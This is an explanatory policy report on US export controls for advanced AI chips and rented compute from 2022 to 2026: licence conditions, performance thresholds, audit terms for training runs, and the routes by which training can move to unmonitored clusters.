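# Attaching audit and monitoring conditions to exports of AI chips and compute, and the risk of unmonitored training clusters

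## What it means to attach conditions to AI chips and compute

Governments use export controls to decide who abroad may buy goods with military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the processors that train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls and can refuse a sale, allow it freely, or allow it with conditions. A condition is a duty that the buyer or seller must meet for a chip sale or a rental of computing power ("compute") to be lawful. For example, the buyer may have to admit inspectors, or the seller may have to report who the final customer is.

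Conditions can give a government some knowledge of what happens to the chips. They also burden buyers, who may then look for compute that nobody monitors. It is unclear whether conditions bring more training under observation than they drive away. Most of the evidence comes from outright bans, and buyers may respond differently to conditions.

### How much hardware a training run needs

Training a model means passing data through it many times while adjusting the numbers inside it, and most of that work is the multiplication and addition of large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual AI chips, do many such operations at once. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A simple rule gives the estimate:

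FLOP in the run = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the size above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Completing it in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, data-centre GPUs from the US company Nvidia. A single H100 would need roughly 8,000 years. These figures assume that each chip achieves 40% of its peak of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.

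The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. The developer needs about 43,000 chips if they run at 30% of peak speed and about 26,000 at 50%, while a developer willing to wait a year needs only 8,000. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed and halves the chip count. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure relies on sparsity, a feature that skips zeros in the data and, according to Nvidia's architecture notes, doubles the standard speed. Estimates of ordinary training therefore use half the datasheet figure.

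The chips also have to work as one machine. Each holds only part of the model or data, so they exchange intermediate results throughout the run, and slow links leave fast chips idle. The first US rule therefore covered only chips that combined high processing speed with at least 600 gigabytes a second of bandwidth to other hardware. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips with slower links (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly still trained on a few thousand H800s, with extra software work to make up for the lower bandwidth.

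Clusters keep growing because the compute AI models need is rising faster than chip speed, and developers make up the difference mostly by using more chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed doubles every 6 to 10 months, and find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubles every 1.43 years (about 17 months).

Few companies can supply these AI chips. AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit calculations, yet Del Sozzo and colleagues expect no major shift in the market, partly because Nvidia's CUDA software is still more efficient and has better outside support than its rivals' software. Manufacturing the chips is even harder than designing them. Nvidia's recent chips use a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC tailored to them, are nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and need stacks of high-bandwidth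 memory, in which US and Korean producers lead. The output of Huawei, the main Chinese designer, was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, according to an estimate that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. Because there are so few sellers, a government with authority over them can set terms for a large part of the world's supply.

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure of the single chip called total processing performance (TPP):

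TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The H100 performs 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, the figure in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. If the results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest, and it ignores sparsity. The main licence threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A second test covers smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre.

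Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all covered chips in a group, about 515 million for the 32,500 H100s above. Neither measure accounts for memory. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has the same TPP, but its larger and faster memory makes it better for many jobs.

### How a US export licence works

Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the use. Sellers who need one apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews each application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default, and officials weigh the buyer, the purpose and the risk of diversion, which is when a chip is moved after export to a place or user its licence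 does not allow.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied the presumption of denial to 22 restricted countries, which are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Most other destinations that needed a licence got a presumption of approval. In practice, a presumption of denial works much like a ban, so findings about China from October 2022 to the end of 2025 are mainly findings about a ban.

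Exporters may have to meet conditions to have a licence application reviewed case by case. In the January 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips such as the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, provided that applicants meet a list of terms. Meeting a condition can also remove the need for a licence. Under the remote access rule of November 2026, US-headquartered companies can receive chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, without a licence as long as the supplier files monthly reports.

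Since 17 November 2023, a company has needed a licence wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese. Exporters came to doubt that this rule still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a later regulation that had absorbed part of it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it does.

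US export controls attach to the chip itself, so they continue to apply after its first sale. If a Singapore distributor ships a controlled server to Thailand, that counts as a reexport and can need its own licence. A transfer within one foreign country can also need a licence, as can a change of use even without a transfer. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can fall under a new requirement if the centre starts serving different customers. Foreign direct product rules extend the controls to chips made abroad with US technology.

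These duties apply even to people who never dealt with an American seller. An operator breaks US law if it buys GPUs knowing they were exported without the required licence, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq. The advisory puts the civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Criminal cases can bring up to 20 years in prison. A large data centre operator may be more afraid that BIS will cut it off from future chips, but none of these penalties deters a shell company that expects to disappear after one shipment.

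### Denying compute and seeing its use

People who argue about chip controls often confuse two aims: denial, which leaves the buyer with less compute, and visibility, which lets someone outside the buyer's company know how it uses the compute it has.

The stated purpose of the October 2023 rule was denial, which is fairly easy to measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's most powerful chip with the most powerful one it could export to a restricted country. The gap was 23.6-fold under the thresholds in force in 2025 and fell to 3.54-fold after the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow exports of the H200. Both ratios assume that the controls work and that no foreign maker sells a comparable chip. They don't measure visibility, since a buyer could be under constant inspection or none at all, both before and after the change.

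Governments can require reporting on AI compute without denying anyone chips. The US executive order of October 2023 on AI, for example, required developers of very large models to report their training runs and cloud companies to report very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An agency that refuses a chip sale needs some visibility to know whether the buyer got chips anyway. Ansari finds that the chip controls assume, but do not themselves provide, the ability to verify the user and the use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from getting equivalent compute through the cloud. But gaining visibility may require a government to allow some sales it would otherwise refuse. A foreign company lets inspectors in because it gets chips in return, and a government that refuses every sale has nothing to offer it.

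Chip export policy also has a commercial motive. When BIS announced the January 2026 chip rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). That is an argument about market share, which a sale can increase even if Washington learns nothing about what the chips compute.

Visibility can cover where the chips are, who uses them, or what they compute, and knowing one does not establish the others. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could hold exactly the chips its licence lists, at the right address, while a company in Shanghai rents all of them over the internet. A location check would find nothing wrong. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods, should identify the company in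 Shanghai, but the seller may have only the company's word for what it runs. This matters legally because the remote access rule exempts compute used only to rank or suggest products and content, subject to a report, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Location and identity checks cannot show whether a customer keeps to those uses.

The available tools monitor different aspects of chip use. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would have BIS require location tracking, which shows where chips are. Power meters show that a site is running a large, steady workload, though a climate simulation can look much like a training run. Cloud billing records link chips and hours to a customer. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari cautions that this was with cooperative operators and that nobody has systematically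 tested it against customers who disguise their work. Tamper-proof counters on the chip would measure the computation directly, but no working prototypes exist.

### Unmonitored clusters

An unmonitored cluster is a group of linked chips that is large enough for the training run at issue and lacks an outside check on its location, its users or its workloads. Lacking any one of these checks is enough, so it is useful to specify which are missing. A 90-day run at the rates above needs about 3,250 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Ansari observes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of verifying them. No outside body, then, checks the workloads of most of the world's large clusters today, including those in countries that worry about unmonitored training.

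Training can reach such a cluster in four ways:

- Smuggled chips. A buyer diverts them from the destination on the licence, often through a third country, and then has every reason to hide both the site and its owner.
- Rented chips abroad. The hardware may sit lawfully in a known building while nobody outside checks the customers. BIS itself used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, a position that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts with the new rule.
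- Chips from other makers. If neither the chip nor the technology behind it is American, a US condition has nothing to attach to.
- Chips freed by new supply. Suppose a Chinese retailer runs its product recommendations on 10,000 older chips and then gets licensed H200s for that job. It can now train a model on the older ones. Every licensed chip is in the right place, with the right user, doing the permitted work.

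The last of these depends on fungibility, the degree to which one chip can substitute for another. It is the hardest to address through a licence, because an auditor could inspect every licensed chip and find no breach.

Displacement occurs only when a condition or a ban causes training to move from a monitored site to an unmonitored one. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand entered lists of the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, and how new data centres in those countries rented compute to Chinese companies. This response to a ban is good evidence that buyers will cross a border for compute, but much weaker evidence of lost observation, because no outside body had been checking workloads in Chinese data centres before the companies started renting elsewhere.

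### US rules from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS issued most of these as interim final rules, which take effect at once or soon after publication while the agency still collects comments.

- 7 October 2022: BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips bound for China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightened the chip controls, which now caught the A800 and H800, and revised those on chipmaking equipment in a companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
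- 4 April 2024: BIS published corrections and clarifications to both October 2023 rules, as Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) records.
- 2 December 2024: BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and two foreign direct product rules, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI.
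- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- 16 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for the companies that manufacture and package chips.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
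- December 2025: The Trump administration agreed to H200 exports to approved customers, with a 25% fee on the sales for the US government.
- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 chip rule, opened case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China and Macau, on conditions.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that the headquarters rule still applied worldwide.
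- 15 November 2026: BIS announced the remote access rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council.
- 19 November 2026: The remote access rule took effect and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

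## Choosing the terms for a chip sale

A government that attaches conditions to AI chip sales has to decide what buyers must reveal, who will check it and how breaches will be penalised. The United States has tried several sets of conditions since 2024. BIS offered to approve foreign data centres in advance, wrote a worldwide licensing system and then abandoned it, made separate arrangements for favoured companies in the Gulf, and allowed H200 sales to China subject to a list of certifications. Several of these never took effect, so there is much more evidence of what officials wanted to require than of how buyers respond.

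### Approving a data centre in advance

Exporters usually apply for a licence to make particular sales. In October 2024 BIS created an alternative, the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let an operator receive chips without further licences after one long review. The rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024), excluded countries under a US arms embargo, so no data centre in China could apply.

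An applicant had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and disclose any dealings with organisations on US sanctions lists. It also had to describe its physical security, its cybersecurity and how much compute each intended use would need. The applicant's national government had to assure the US government that the technology would be used safely. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then reviewed the application. BIS said it would list each approved data centre in its regulations by name and location.

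After approval, the operator had to send BIS a report twice a year with an inventory of the chips received, including dates and recipients, a description of how it was using its compute, and a list of its customers and what each was doing. It had to let US officials review its records, including on site. It could move chips to another building in the same country only if BIS had approved that building for the same operator. The approval letter could add terms, such as a cap on the computing power supplied to countries of concern.

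If an operator broke the terms, the US government could revise, suspend or revoke its approval. Revocation would have stopped future deliveries but would not have recovered chips already delivered. The report for January to June was not due until 15 July, so a 90-day training run that began on 1 January would have ended more than three months before BIS read about it.

BIS expected only about ten applications to the programme and reorganised it within four months. The remote access rule of November 2026 then removed the programme, although the National Law Review notes that the older validated end-user scheme for other goods is still in place.

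### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 reorganised the controls and extended the same terms to most of the world. Companies and countries that accepted security measures would get access to large clusters and the most advanced US models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Close allies could buy without limit, countries under arms embargoes stayed blocked, and the rest faced quotas.

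Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the rule split data-centre approvals into two kinds. A "national" validated end user could build in one country, within a limit on the chips that country could receive. A "universal" one could build in many countries, within limits on how it spread its computing power among them. Each kind had its own security and access conditions. The rule also created a control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

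Small buyers could avoid these terms. WilmerHale reports that exporters could have shipped more than 24 million in aggregate TPP, or over 1,500 H100s, without a licence as a low-volume order. At the rates used earlier, a cluster of 1,500 H100s would need more than six months to train a model using 10^25 FLOP.

BIS gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule. The remote access rule then rescinded it, stating that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Diffusion Rule therefore produced many predictions about how buyers would react to security terms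 but no data on their reactions.

### Terms for the Gulf

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but did not publish these in detail. G42 also has its own compliance system, called the Regulated Technology Environment. Such a system can screen customers and log who uses which chips, but because G42 runs it, it helps outsiders monitor chip use only if somebody outside G42 can inspect the logs.

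The best-documented term is commercial. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another US chip designer, to supply the two countries required a dollar of investment in US AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) also reports that the UAE's access depends on matching investment. This term raises the price of the chips but does not provide for monitoring of any training.

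In July 2026 BIS dropped the UAE licence requirement for a list of approved recipients. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight US companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also lists G42 and its affiliate Core42, but only until 6 April 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must become US companies or apply again.

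The July rule's main term exempts a shipment from the licence requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Companies apply to BIS to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's ability to comply and its record.

The rule adds no inspection or usage-reporting requirements for these chips. BIS relies instead on the UAE's own export controls and on a US export control officer stationed there. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the general prohibitions on weapons-related and military-intelligence uses still apply, as does the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Most other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, but BIS now reviews their applications under a presumption of approval.

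Dropping the licence also removes a chance for BIS to ask about a sale. BIS expected the July rule to reduce applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers, and each application would have included details of a specific buyer and purpose. The UAE now has better access than it had under the 2024 programme, while the published terms require less information from its approved companies.

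### The draft of March 2026

The Trump administration came close to a global system of its own. On 26 February 2026 a draft rule went to other agencies for comment, and reporters who obtained its contents described terms that grew heavier with the size of the purchase:

- For up to 1,000 GB300s, BIS would have offered accelerated approval.
- For medium-sized clusters, the buyer would have needed clearance from the Commerce Department before the exporter could apply for a licence. It would have had to disclose its business activities and how it used the infrastructure, and let US officials inspect the site.
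- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government to Washington, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.
- For 200,000 or more chips under one organisation in one country, the governments would have negotiated directly, with security guarantees or investment in US data centres as the price.

Scaling the terms in this way makes sense if the aim is to detect large training runs. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, 200,000 of them could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, compared with 3 × 10^24 for 1,000. But a buyer could stay under the lower boundary by placing several orders of just under 1,000 chips through different companies, then link the sites. To prevent this, BIS would have had to add up purchases by common owners.

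The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. One US official said it had always been a draft, and a former official said the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with security. The proposal would have given BIS's licensing office a large role in reviewing exports case by case (Eastland, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, 2026). No later US rule has adopted the draft's size tiers or the inspections that came with them.

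### The January 2026 terms for China

The January 2026 chip rule is the most detailed set of terms now in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it in the Federal Register (91 FR 1684). To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, an exporter must certify that it meets every condition.

The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The H200's TPP is 15,832, so a chip nearly a third faster could still meet the TPP limit, but BIS described the policy as covering only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. That should stop a manufacturer from designing a new chip just under the limits, as Nvidia did under earlier rules with the A800 and H800.

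To protect American buyers, the exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, and that chip factories will not fill the Chinese order with capacity they would otherwise have used for US customers.

The volume cap limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what US customers have received, measured in aggregate TPP since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Those chips could train fifteen models of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if the buyers could link them into clusters of the right size. The cap keeps China's supply of a given chip below America's, but it isn't designed to limit the size of any single Chinese cluster. It also stops rising once US customers move on to newer chips.

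Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must test the chips to confirm that they perform as the application describes. It can test a sample of its own choosing. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee, have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China, which makes them subject to US customs. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds.

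The remaining conditions concern the Chinese customer. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them;
- obtain the customer's know-your-customer procedures and pass them to BIS;
- describe the physical security of the site;
- list any intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela;
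- verify, if the customer rents out computing power, that it will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name unless BIS agrees, or let a prohibited party use a model trained on them.

An exporter that cannot certify all this faces a presumption of denial, and one that certifies falsely faces the ordinary penalties of export law. BIS commits to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by any method it chooses, but the rule gives it no standing right to enter a Chinese data centre and requires no regular reports after delivery. An individual licence could add either. The rule makes the exporter certify facts that mostly only its customer can know, even though the exporter has a financial interest in the sale.

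Oddly, the rule is also more favourable where the United States is less likely to get the local government's cooperation in checking a site. A Chinese company can seek an H200 licence for a data centre in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

### What the terms reveal

| Terms | Status at the end of November 2026 | Location | User | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
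| Data Center Validated End User programme | Removed | Approved sites, chip inventory, on-site reviews | Customer list twice a year | Operator's description of its own and its customers' use |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, now rescinded | Limits by country | Approved companies | Control on exporting advanced model weights |
| G42 and Humain approvals | Granted November 2025 | Reporting required, details unpublished | Reporting required, details unpublished | Unknown |
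| UAE approved list | In force | Country only; the entries for G42 and Core42 give no address | All end users must be on the list | General prohibitions only |
| March 2026 draft | Withdrawn | Inspections for medium-sized clusters | Buyer's business activities | Disclosure of how the buyer used the infrastructure |
| January 2026 chip rule | In force | Recipient and site security, before export | Customer checks and list of foreign cloud users | Certification of no military use; limits on transferring weights |

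Almost none of these regimes verifies what buyers train, though the Data Center Validated End User programme did require operators to describe how they and their customers used the compute. An operator could have written "training language models for commercial customers" and arguably complied, because the rule set no level of detail and did not mention the size of a run. US officials could review the records behind the report, but the rule did not require operators to keep logs showing what had run on the chips.

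Among the terms in force, the January 2026 rule comes closest, with its limit on transferring weights. Enforcing that limit requires knowing which models were trained on the licensed chips. But the customer does not have to keep a register of them, so an inspector who found a suspicious model on another company's servers would struggle to prove where it was trained. The limit also applies only to where a model goes after training. The customer may train a model of any size, for any purpose outside the military and weapons categories, without telling BIS.

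A BIS policy statement of May 2025, which Mondaq summarises, warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese-headquartered customers is a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. Exporters who take that seriously will ask who the customer is and whether it plans to train models, but they have no duty to find out what it trained.

### What a term on training would require

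A term for monitoring training would first have to define which runs must be reported, most simply by total FLOP. The definition would need to cover further training of existing models and runs split across several sites, or developers could avoid reporting by dividing a large run into small ones. Before a run above the threshold began, the data centre would give BIS or an auditor the customer's name, the number of chips, the number format and the expected duration. Cloud operators often cannot see what their tenants compute, so their rental contracts would have to require tenants to report the same information.

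Declarations alone would not be enough, because the runs that matter most are those a developer leaves out. An auditor could look for them by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done:

undeclared capacity = total capacity of the site − capacity used by verified work

A site with 10,000 H200s running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed can perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. A hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP would use about a sixth of that, so the operator would have to account for at least five-sixths of its chip-hours before an auditor could rule out such a run. If developers trained with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, the unexplained share would have to stay below about a twelfth.

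This is a demanding standard for a busy cloud business. Meeting it would require job records that link every chip-hour to a customer, and some independent measurement, such as power readings or samples of network traffic, to catch false records. Ansari's caution about software that classifies workloads applies here too. BIS would also need reports more than twice a year to have a chance of stopping a training run before it finished.

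Even complete accounts would show only the size of the training. To learn what a model is for or what it can do, someone would have to look at the training data or test the finished model, and developers guard both. A government could instead require only a register of every model above a set size trained on the licensed chips, with the developer's name and a digital fingerprint of the weights. An auditor could then use the register to check compliance with the January 2026 limit on transferring weights.

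The terms would need a penalty for breach that works during a training run as well as after it. Suspending further deliveries is the obvious choice because it doesn't require a foreign court, but it works only while the buyer still wants more American chips.

### Conditions, bans and free sale

The reason to sell chips with conditions is that the same chips can serve hospitals and armies, and an unconditional sale leaves the exporter no way to tell civilian from military use. When BIS set up the data-centre programme in 2024, it argued that advanced chips in "highly trusted environments" could bring scientific and economic benefits, but that foreign adversaries wanted the same hardware for military AI.

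Besides Kessler's commercial argument against a ban, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed that the conditions in the January 2026 rule would give it more transparency about the exported chips. It expected 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. This is a modest point in favour of conditions, since few companies apply when refusal is nearly certain, and BIS then does not see their customer lists. However, the increase was only a forecast, and BIS would learn about intended buyers from the extra applications, not about training.

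Opponents of the Diffusion Rule wanted fewer conditions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. Nvidia and AMD expected the limits to push some countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

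Most of these complaints are about quotas and rank. A rule that let a Polish data centre buy unlimited chips in return for reports on large training runs would remove Regnier's objection and much of Smith's. The companies also had sales at stake, and their prediction about Chinese suppliers went untested because the rule ended early. Smith's point about reliability is harder to answer. BIS created, reorganised and removed the data-centre programme in little more than two years, which gives a company reason to doubt that opening its records would secure years of supply.

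Supporters of a ban object to the number of chips sold. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips and thereby matching the United States in AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest too. He wrote before BIS offered China the H200 on conditions, but his argument still applies, because customer checks and physical security don't reduce a chip's computing power. In the example above, the 50% cap would let half a million H200s into China even if every certification were true.

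Defenders of conditions can reply that some of those models would be trained anyway, on chips with no conditions attached. The strength of this reply depends on how much compute China can get from other sources. It also depends on whether the conditions give Washington more information about the training than it would otherwise have, and the January 2026 rule requires very little such information.

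## Setting terms for compute rented from a distance

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips, or does not want the terms that come with them, can rent time on chips in another country. Until November 2026 the United States had no settled rule against this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for large rentals, and it relies on chip sellers and data centres to find out who is renting.

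### Why a control on chips misses a tenant

Suppose that in early 2026 a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor. The exporter would have checked the destination, the recipient and the stated use, and found that it needed no licence. A developer in Hangzhou could then have opened an account, uploaded its code and data, trained a model for three months and downloaded the weights. No chip would have gone to China. The download would have needed no licence either, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights.

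BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider does not ship or transmit "any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

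The October 2023 chip rule came closer to covering companies that rent computing power. It required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. The National Law Review points out that it did not state whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's example was a Chinese cloud provider that takes possession of chips outside China, so most readers would not have thought of a Chinese company renting computing power in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies still appeared free to rent chips in Johor, though they could not buy them there.

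Renting compute has an advantage over exporting chips for a government that wants to observe training. The provider keeps billing records, controls the building and can cut a customer off mid-run, whereas nobody can recall a chip after shipping it.

### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, builds on that advantage. It proposes that the US government require cloud companies to verify customers, as banks do, once their use passes a compute threshold that officials would adjust. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Export controls could then become more precise, because a government can limit how much compute a tenant uses and suspend its access at any time.

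Heim, Egan and others went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), arguing that compute providers could secure AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. Their main technical claim was that providers already hold most of the information needed to estimate, without reading a customer's data, whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it has used.

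In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when they learned that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, as Blank Rome explains. They would have had to impose the same duties on foreign resellers of their services. The civil penalties would have been about the same as those for breaking the export rules.

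The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal neither explained what an adequate "risk-based" identity programme would contain nor gave a workable standard for deciding which training to report. It also argued that the definition of a provider did not account for companies that can get little customer information, such as a server wholesaler that may know only the reseller. The group wanted Commerce to encourage industry-vetted anti-abuse programmes before imposing any rule.

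The objection about standards is fair, and the proposal had another weakness. If providers must report a training run only once they become aware of it, a provider that never looks has nothing to report. Heim and his colleagues would require providers to check the usage data they already have. That should work for ordinary customers, but less well for customers who disguise their jobs or spread them over several accounts.

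*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the rule's requirement to report AI training. The rule's identity checks were based on an older order from January 2021.

### What the remote access rule requires

Under the remote access rule of November 2026, the duty starts with the supplier of the chips. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute (more than 12 million in aggregate TPP) to a company from a restricted country. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) commits to reviewing applications case by case. The rule is therefore formally a condition on renting, not a ban, although BIS could turn it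 into a ban by refusing most applications.

A tenant counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a wider group, including any company located in such a country or owned or controlled from one. BIS's own summary uses the headquarters test for the licence and lists ownership and control among the things that suppliers and data centres must check. On BIS's reading, a German carmaker's Shanghai office could rent compute in Malaysia without triggering the rule. A supplier would need to ask about a minority Chinese stake in a Singapore start-up, but the stake would not automatically require a licence.

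The rule covers compute provided "to or for" a restricted company, so using a middleman does not remove the need for a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. If a Singapore firm rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre to train a model for a client in Beijing, the data centre is providing compute for that client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to ask about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the answers.

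**Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the compute across sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that gives one Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore supplies about 6.3 million in aggregate TPP at each site. Neither site passes the threshold alone, but if the provider has linked them, BIS counts them together as 12.7 million.

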